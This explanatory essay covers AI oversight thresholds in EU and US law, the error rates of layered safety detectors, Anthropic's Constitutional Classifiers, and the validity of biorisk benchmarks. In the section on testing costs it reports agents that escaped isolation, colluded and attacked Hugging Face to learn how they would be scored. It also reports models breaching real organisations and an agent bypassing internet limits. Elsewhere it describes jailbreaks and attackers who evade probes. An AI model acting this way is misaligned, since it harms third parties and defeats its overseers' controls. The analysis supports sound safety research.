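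Whether to raise the threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous. The chairs point out that the Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that view, the threshold should rise as the best models improve. This is reasonable for hacking, where defenders can use the newest models to fix the flaws that older ones can find. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start an epidemic is still dangerous after a better one appears. California's legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it warns in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then require further legislation.

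The existence of other models can also lower the standard. The Code exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. California's SB 53 is stricter. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the other source is not itself an AI model of this general kind. The two rules cover different things, but SB 53's wording prevents developers from excusing their models' answers by showing that each other's models give the same ones.

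Of the three measures, capability is the most closely tied to danger, which is why the Code requires developers to define their risk levels by capability. Google similarly attaches lighter safeguards to its Tracked Capability Levels. But capability is a poor basis for deciding who must run tests, because developers can only learn it by testing. It is a better basis for deciding how much more testing to require of developers the law already covers.

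Revenue is easy to verify from a company's accounts, but it measures the company's ability to pay for checks and is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train an extremely capable model and still fall below the $500 million threshold. The California and New York laws would require it to report critical incidents, but not to publish a framework for preventing them.

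Legislators have also changed these thresholds for political reasons. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that SB 53's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The same changes removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, a state department must recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. New York's law originally combined the computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Training cost was arguably a better guide to risk than revenue, since it at least measured something about the model.

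### What checking costs

The most visible drawback is delay. Twenty business days is four weeks, and a developer that finds an unacceptable risk then has to add safeguards and test again. People who would benefit from the model also have to wait, such as a hospital whose computer network has weaknesses the model could find. The Code makes some allowance for this by letting a developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith release a model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later.

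Detectors also burden people whose harmless requests they wrongly block. If a service receives ten million harmless requests a day, a detector that wrongly blocks one in a thousand will turn away 10,000 of them. These errors won't be spread evenly, because a medical researcher who asks about viruses is far more likely to set off a detector for biological weapons than someone who asks for a recipe. The Code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's value to medicine, and acknowledges that this takes more technical effort.

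Tests can also cause harm directly. A realistic test of hacking ability gives a capable model a target, tools and instructions to attack. In 2026, several such tests reached real organisations.

The largest was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive appeared to be to learn how the evaluation would score them, so the test gave them a reason to attack a company that had no part in it. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*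 (2026).

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations were misconfigured, and that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Three months passed before the public heard about what had gone wrong in April, and that delay matters as much as the breaches.

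Anthropic then halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. In response, OpenAI paused other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

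Stopping a dangerous test is sensible, but while it is suspended, nobody learns from it what the newest models can do. The incidents are therefore a reason to contain tests better rather than to test hacking ability less. Containment is part of the work of running a test, and that work grows as models become more capable. Before running a test that was safe with last year's model on this year's, a developer may need stronger isolation, live monitoring and someone with the authority to stop it.

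### Loopholes and entrenchment

Critics of light checks worry that developers will use them to avoid serious ones. Their best argument is that, under the Code, the developer chooses the trigger points, picks the reference model and judges whether an increase in ability is minor, and it saves time and money by judging generously. In the United States, the penalties may not be large enough to discourage this. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

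Defenders can reply that a developer can't make these decisions in secret, because the Code requires it to justify, in its report to the AI Office, any claim that its model is similarly safe. Reducing checks on such models also frees evaluators to work on the few that might be dangerous. This reply is strong if the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read the reports critically. The drafting chairs were not confident that it did. They called for more such staff and supported a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

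The opposite worry is that heavy checks protect large companies from competition. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A fixed cost of $5 million a year, for example, would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 25 percent for one that earns $20 million. Vague rules make this worse, because a large company can afford lawyers to interpret them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the original RAISE bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

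This worry looks overstated for current laws. They apply to very few companies, and a business with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from the heaviest American duties even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. According to the New York law, the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so they were already doing much of what it requires. The worry would be more justified if the EU kept its threshold at 10^25 operations while hundreds of ordinary models passed it.

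Critics also say that heavy checks slow useful work. Staged access, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard, partly addresses this. A developer can first give a model to vetted users, such as security teams or medical researchers, and widen access as evidence comes in. But somebody has to vet the users, and a small laboratory without connections may wait longer for access than a famous one.

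The two worries conflict because the exemptions that protect small companies could also become loopholes. It helps to separate relief for size from relief for low risk. A small company has a good claim to simpler paperwork, but its size is no reason to skip a test for a dangerous ability, because an epidemic caused with the help of its model would be no less harmful than one caused with the help of a large company's. The Code mostly respects this distinction, but the American laws do so less well because they don't require a frontier developer with low revenue to have a safety framework.

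Reducing requirements for low-risk models is easier to defend, but only if the light checks used to identify those models are reliable. One way to test this, which the Code does not require, would be to run the full assessment on a random sample of exempted models, much as OpenAI samples activity that its monitors have passed.

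## Hits, misses and false alarms when detectors are layered

When a quick test decides which AI models get a full assessment, the test and the assessment work as two layered detectors. Developers layer the detectors that screen a chatbot's requests in the same way. These detectors screen so many requests that small error rates have large effects. A detector that classifies 95 percent of requests correctly can still be wrong about almost every request it flags if harmful requests are rare.

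### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a detector that uses little compute screens them all. Its sensitivity is 99 percent and its false-positive rate is 5 percent. It flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests, but it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 0.2 percent of its flags are correct.

The general formula is:

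share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If half of the requests were harmful, 95 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct. Researchers often test detectors on balanced collections like this. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used test sets in which exactly half of the conversations were high-stakes. If the test cases are realistic, sensitivity and the false-positive rate can carry over to real traffic, but the share of correct flags can't.

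### Two detectors in series or in parallel

When two detectors run in series, the second examines only what the first flags, and the system flags a request only if both do. When they run in parallel, both examine every request, and the system flags a request if either does. If the detectors err independently, the combined rates are as follows, where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities and f₁ and f₂ are the false-positive rates.

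| | In series | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | s₁ × s₂ | 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) |
| **False-positive rate** | f₁ × f₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |

Suppose the example also has a second, more expensive detector with a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In series, it receives the 99 harmful and 49,995 harmless requests that the first detector flagged. It flags about 94 of the harmful ones and 500 of the harmless ones.

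| Arrangement | Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 99 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Second detector alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both in series | 94 | 500 | 16% |
| Both in parallel | Almost 100 | 59,494 | 0.2% |

The series arrangement misses six harmful requests, one more than the second detector alone, but it raises a twentieth as many false alarms and uses the expensive detector on only 5 percent of requests. The parallel arrangement misses almost none, but blocking every request it flags would turn away nearly 60,000 harmless ones.

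The series works so well because each independent stage multiplies the odds that a flagged request is harmful by the stage's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. The first stage multiplies them by about 20, which raises them to 1 to 505, and the second multiplies them by 95, which raises them to roughly 1 to 5. Raising the second stage's sensitivity from 95 to 100 percent would improve these odds by only about a twentieth, whereas halving its false-positive rate would double them.

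When detectors run in series, nothing corrects the first stage's misses. In the example, the first stage passed about 950,000 requests, one of which was harmful. A random 5 percent sample, like the one OpenAI reviews, would mean checking about 47,500 requests for a one-in-20 chance of finding the harmful one. When harm is this rare, developers also need to test the detector on failures they have planted.

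### Detectors that make the same mistakes

The formulas for combined rates assume that detectors make errors independently, which is often false. A vaguely worded harmful request may get past every detector, and a medical student's question about nerve agents may set off all of them.

Shared misses do the most damage when detectors run in parallel. If the two detectors in the example were independent, both would miss 1 harmful request in 2,000. If the second detector missed everything that the first one missed, both would miss 1 in 100, so the second would catch nothing new. In series, shared misses help a little, because the system would miss 5 in 100 harmful requests instead of about 6.

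When detectors run in series, the problem is false alarms that they share. If every harmless request that would trigger the second detector also triggered the first, the second stage would raise 9,999 false alarms instead of 500, and the share of correct flags would fall from 16 percent to about 1 percent. The first stage would still save computing power, but it would not prevent any of the second stage's false alarms.

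Most real pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two detectors that examine the same inputs:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 1 and 5 percent, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 0.05 percent to about 0.5 percent. The same formula works for false alarms, where a correlation of 0.2 would raise the number in the series example from 500 to about 4,800.

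Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pairs of detectors missed the same actions, using 560 actions that a system guarding an AI agent should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1 percent of the actions, but both missed 5.2 percent. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent of the actions got past both the rules and the judge, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent.

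A detector's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to a group of detectors. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth when the rules ran alone, but caught nothing new when they ran alongside three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the actions, yet for each group of three judges it caught two or three actions that the group had let through (counting a referral to a human as a miss).

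Yang can't say how much of the judges' overlap comes from their similarity and how much from some actions being hard for anyone to judge. Difficulty explains between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap, depending on the method. Also, nobody was trying to evade the rules. The rules missed 53 percent of a collection of actions from areas they did not target.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who adapted to each safeguard, and their results are less encouraging. They tested seven very different safeguards and looked at which harmful requests got past each one. They could not reliably detect more difference between any two safeguards than between two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards. Combining the safeguards' separate results gave an estimate that the full set would refuse 60 percent of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83 percent. The models were small and old, and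 the uncertainty was wide, so the study doesn't show that different safeguards always fail together. But it does show that developers should measure a combination of detectors as a whole, since multiplying their separate error rates can be badly misleading.

### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors score each request, and the developer sets the threshold score for flagging one. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also raises more false alarms. The following table shows the worked example with different thresholds for the first stage and the second stage unchanged. The strict and loose rates are invented.

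| First-stage threshold | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | Requests sent to second stage | Harmful requests missed | Final false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% and 1% | About 10,000 | 14 or 15 | 100 |
| Original | 99% and 5% | About 50,000 | 6 | 500 |
| Loose | 99.9% and 20% | About 200,000 | 5 | 2,000 |

The loose threshold catches about one more harmful request than the original, but it produces 1,500 more false alarms and gives the second stage four times as much work. This is not worthwhile for most purposes, because five of the original six misses happen at the second stage, but it might be for a danger as severe as an epidemic.

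Developers balance misses against false alarms in different ways. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, gave each kind of error a weight and minimised the weighted total. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks had a weight of 2.

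These weights apply to rates, so the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss depends on how common harmful requests are. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counts as much as ten points of misses. In the worked example, flagging about 10,000 harmless requests therefore counts as much as missing ten harmful ones, or 1,000 false alarms per miss. If harmful requests were ten times as common, the same weights would give only 100 false alarms per miss. A thousand to one seems reasonable for a beginner's question about breaking into a website, but it would be hard to defend for a detector of biological weapons.

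### What a single score can hide

Papers often summarise a detector's performance at every threshold in one number, the area under the curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

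The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to all false-positive rates, and most of them are far too high to use. A detector that catches nothing until its false-positive rate reaches 1 percent, and everything after that, would have an area of 0.99, which looks excellent. In the worked example, it would raise 9,999 false alarms before it caught its first harmful request.

McKenzie and colleagues built detectors for "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's answer might lead to significant harm. The detectors' average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1 percent the best one caught only 43 percent of the high-stakes cases. The best of the language models they tested for comparison, which need much more computation, caught 55 percent. They concluded that neither their detectors nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms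 directly affect users. As a first stage, where a false alarm only leads to another check, their detectors could run at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 percent and catch far more.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, avoid part of the problem by measuring the area under the ROC curve only between false-positive rates of 0.1 and 10 percent, with those rates on a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1 to 1 percent therefore counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 percent. They found sensitivity at a single false-positive rate too noisy to use instead. Very low rates are also hard to measure, because at a rate of 0.05 percent, a test on 5,000 harmless conversations would produce only two or three false alarms.

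### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of layered detectors in a commercial chatbot. They defend against jailbreaks, which get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. The greatest worry is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject such as chemical weapons.

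The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic has a language model generate many examples of each kind and trains classifiers on them. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the model's answer and could stop it partway through. They worked in parallel, so either could block the conversation. On a sample of attacks by human testers, Sharma and colleagues report that 14 percent succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2 percent with the request classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. The second classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the first.

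The best-known results come from a separate, automated test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They increased the computation required by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web page about the paper, reports that the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

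The project's other well-known result, that human testers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, should not be combined with these figures because it comes from an earlier prototype. That prototype's thresholds were so strict that it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system for a week. For five days no one got answers to all eight forbidden questions, and then four of the 339 participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers can also keep trying. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 4.4 percent per attempt would give someone with 16 tries about an even chance of at least one success.

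*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation, which puts the detectors in series. The first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5 percent to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Unlike in a simple series, a strong signal from the probe still counts at the second stage.

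A false alarm at the first stage costs some computing time but doesn't refuse anyone, so the probe can have a low threshold. The saving comes from a simple formula:

total cost = cost of first stage + share of requests sent on × cost of second stage

In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on about 10 percent of traffic, so it accounted for about 77 percent of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no compute, removed most of that share. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four designs.

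| Design | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at about 1 percent, an impressive fall. The same page reports that the system's refusal rate is 87 percent lower than the original's, comparing 0.05 percent with the older figure of 0.38 percent. The table gives a comparison that is closer to like for like, and it shows a fall of about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it.

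The gain in security is less certain than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, and 13 in the first generation in 695,000. If the final system were no better than the first, testers would find about four weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. No tester found a universal jailbreak in the final system. But the paid testers also found none in the version without a probe, and experts outside the programme later found one in that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

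The refusal rate comes from a month in which the final system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system's proportions are close to the worked example's, where 5 percent of requests reach the second stage and 0.06 percent end with a flag. Anthropic has not published the base rate of harmful requests, so outsiders can't tell how many refusals were correct. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, at most 100 of the system's 500 refusals per million requests could be correct.

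### Cheap probes as a first stage

Probes need little computing power because they reuse what the language model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes used about a millionth of the computing power of language models that performed similarly. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that putting a probe in front of a large classifier cut the computing power needed for detection to less than a tenth, without significantly reducing performance.

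Sometimes the combination even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, although the weaker probe could only remove cases before they reached the large classifier. This is probably because the two made different mistakes, so the probe filtered out many of the large classifier's false alarms and few of its hits. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. On a collection of past attacks, their probe's scores correlated less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

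Cunningham, Wei and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage for biology differs in checking only whether a conversation is about biology. A second classifier, which takes more compute, then checks for danger. A topic filter should miss few dangerous conversations, because help with a biological weapon has to involve biology, but it also sends a lot of harmless science to the second stage.

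Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, so that their system passes requests with very low probe scores, flags those with very high ones, and sends only the uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8 percent of cases going to the language model, the system made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone. They also report that combining a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash can beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, the error bars were wide and most overlapped. Google has since used this work to put probes into Gemini.

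Researchers disagree about whether probes can withstand determined attackers. Anthropic argues that people find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe that distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an area under the curve of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts from an attacker who knew about it. Their model was far weaker than Claude and their probe was simpler than Anthropic's, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's claim. But it is a reason not to trust a probe just because it did well against people who were attacking something else. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues express the same reservation about their own results. They add that a series of detectors may be easier to attack because anyone who gets past the weak first stage never faces the strong second one.

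Probes can also fail when no attacker is targeting them. When Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in very long prompts, the simplest probe missed 99 percent of them. The improved probe they chose for further study missed only 3 percent, but it missed 42 percent of attacks that another language model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more expensive detector, missed 21 percent of those. In a system with two thresholds, it would check only the attacks whose probe scores fell between them.

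## Whether a test measures the danger it stands for

A detector's measured error rates are only as reliable as the judgment about which test cases are dangerous. This problem is harder for capability evaluations, because evaluators can't safely test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic. They test something safer instead, such as how well the model answers virology questions, and the score is useful only if it is related to the danger.

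Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because traits such as personality can't be measured directly. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test captures such a trait. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, defining construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark's designers set out to measure.

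A benchmark can be divided into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a task and a metric, which together support a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that match exactly. In a test for biological weapons, the phenomenon might be a model's ability to help an amateur make one. If the task is a multiple-choice exam and the metric is the share of correct answers, a developer needs more than a low score to claim that the model is safe to release.

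### Evidence that a test is valid

The easiest evidence to collect is expert opinion on whether the tasks cover the danger, which psychologists call content validity. A virologist can list the stages of a project and check that the test includes each one, especially those where people usually fail. But experts may have forgotten what they found difficult as beginners.

Evaluators can also check whether the test's scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with those from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If a test of dangerous virology ranks models in the same order as a history exam does, it may be measuring general knowledge. Agreement between tests of the same ability is more convincing when their formats differ, since two multiple-choice tests may agree only because some models are good at multiple choice.

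The best evidence that a test measures a danger is that its scores predict real outcomes. A medical school can check whether its entrance exam predicts which students qualify as doctors. Nobody can do this for AI and biological weapons, because no AI-enabled attack has happened, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. Evaluators have to use an intermediate outcome, such as whether beginners do better in a laboratory with a model's help.

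### Two reviews of existing benchmarks

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and a first screening by a language model left 522 papers, and 29 expert reviewers cut these to the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

Only 53.4 percent of the 445 papers offered evidence of construct validity. The reviewers were fairly generous in accepting authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better as evidence. About a third of the papers compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena, and slightly fewer compared it with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

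Many designers had not settled what they were measuring. About a fifth of the papers did not define the phenomenon, and 47.8 percent of the definitions in the others were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean.

Some benchmarks also measure things their designers did not intend. About a fifth required answers in a particular format, such as computer-readable lists, and producing that format can itself be difficult for a model. In a test for a dangerous ability, a model that knows the virology but gets the format wrong will look safer than it is.

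These figures cover benchmarks published up to 2024, most of which test ordinary abilities, so they don't directly measure the quality of the private tests that companies now use for danger thresholds. The reviewers' judgements were also imperfect. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

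*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81 percent) tested only for known risks that the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already anticipated. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety researchers rarely test for, such as poor performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. Only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

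The 81 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because a company that wants to know whether its model can help with a nerve agent should define that risk in advance and test for it. But it is a mistake to treat good scores on a collection of such tests as evidence that a model is safe in general, and only about a third of the benchmarks stated their limits explicitly.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. This is a more serious fault, because a rude joke and usable weapon instructions then count as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

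A failure rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues propose a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are in real use

Their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, show how much difference this can make. It refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, requests for sexual content were also over 100 times as common as requests about self-harm. For every million requests of all kinds, the formula gives about 9,000 failures on sexual content and 11 on self-harm.

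The 11 could still matter more, since one bad answer to a suicidal person can lead to their death. The result has to account for both frequency and severity, as in engineering. Yu and colleagues describe their counts of benchmarks as indicative trends rather than precise measurements, which seems right because the categories take so much judgement to apply.

### From virology questions to laboratory work

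Biology best shows how a proxy can go wrong, because researchers have tested people as well as models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, while recent models scored between 55 and 61 percent on their own. Results like these have influenced companies' decisions to add safeguards.

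Novices who took the test with the help of language models scored 28 percent. They may not have used the same models that scored 55 to 61 percent alone, but the difference suggests that users get much less out of a model than its solo score implies. Few people have taken part in this kind of research. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which included the same virology test, ten people without a scientific background did the written and multiple-choice tasks.

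Answering questions is also very different from growing cells. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the connection directly with a randomised controlled trial. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, and gave 77 of them language models and internet access and the other 76 internet access only. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

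For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for four hours a day. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were, in order, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that carried a fluorescent marker. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

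The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed all three core tasks. The rates were far below what anyone had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

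The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate. If specialists can misjudge a laboratory trial this badly, their opinion that a written test covers the right material is not enough to validate the test.

The trial is good evidence against using a high written score to predict what a beginner will achieve, but it does not show that the models were useless. With only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with a success rate with the models anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

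Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect, but they put the chance of some benefit at about 85 percent.

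Partial progress suggests a modest benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial also can't show whether higher scores on written tests predict more real help. That would require comparing how much several models with different scores helped people, but participants could switch freely between models, so the trial produced only one overall result.

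The setting also differed from a real attempt to make a weapon. The participants' work was easier because they had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the tasks into one project. But they had limited hours and no outside help, and they were not allowed to study at home. Trained scientists might have got more from the same models by recognising bad answers. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

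### What held the novices back

The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial. Whether the result still applies depends largely on why the trial's models helped so little.

One explanation is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. A model can describe healthy cells, but a beginner still has to recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, better answers from newer models may not help novices much.

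Another explanation is that the models gave wrong answers. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, analysed participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method, while a 2026 model got both right. If this explanation is right, the trial's reassuring result would quickly go out of date.

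The trial's results give the second explanation some support. More than half of the participants without a model succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on hands-on skill. DNA assembly, where the models often supplied incorrect sequences and reagents, was much harder for both groups. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which has a stake in whether its virology test measures something important.

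If the models gave poor advice on the work that their tests seemed to cover, the questions are probably part of the problem. Experts write them in technical language and include the details that matter. A beginner often doesn't know which details matter and can't tell a plausible answer from a correct one. An improved written test could use the questions that the novices in the trial asked. It would still be a proxy, but a closer one, and it would cost far less than an eight-week laboratory trial.

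Some newer evaluations are closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics have not yet made public, so the model can't have memorised published answers. However, the test measures forecasting, which is different from helping someone carry out an experiment.

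Anthropic had teams of experts do a research exercise using Claude Mythos 5.2. thezvi quotes the results from the company's report on the model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

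These numbers support different conclusions, and thezvi complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have crossed its next threshold. The participants' own estimates may also be unreliable. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more confident over time that models would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that the models had helped.

### When a refusal is the wrong answer

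The most common proxy in alignment evaluations and safeguard tests is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests a model declines. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) starts instead from whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely and how severe the harm would be. The company admits that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

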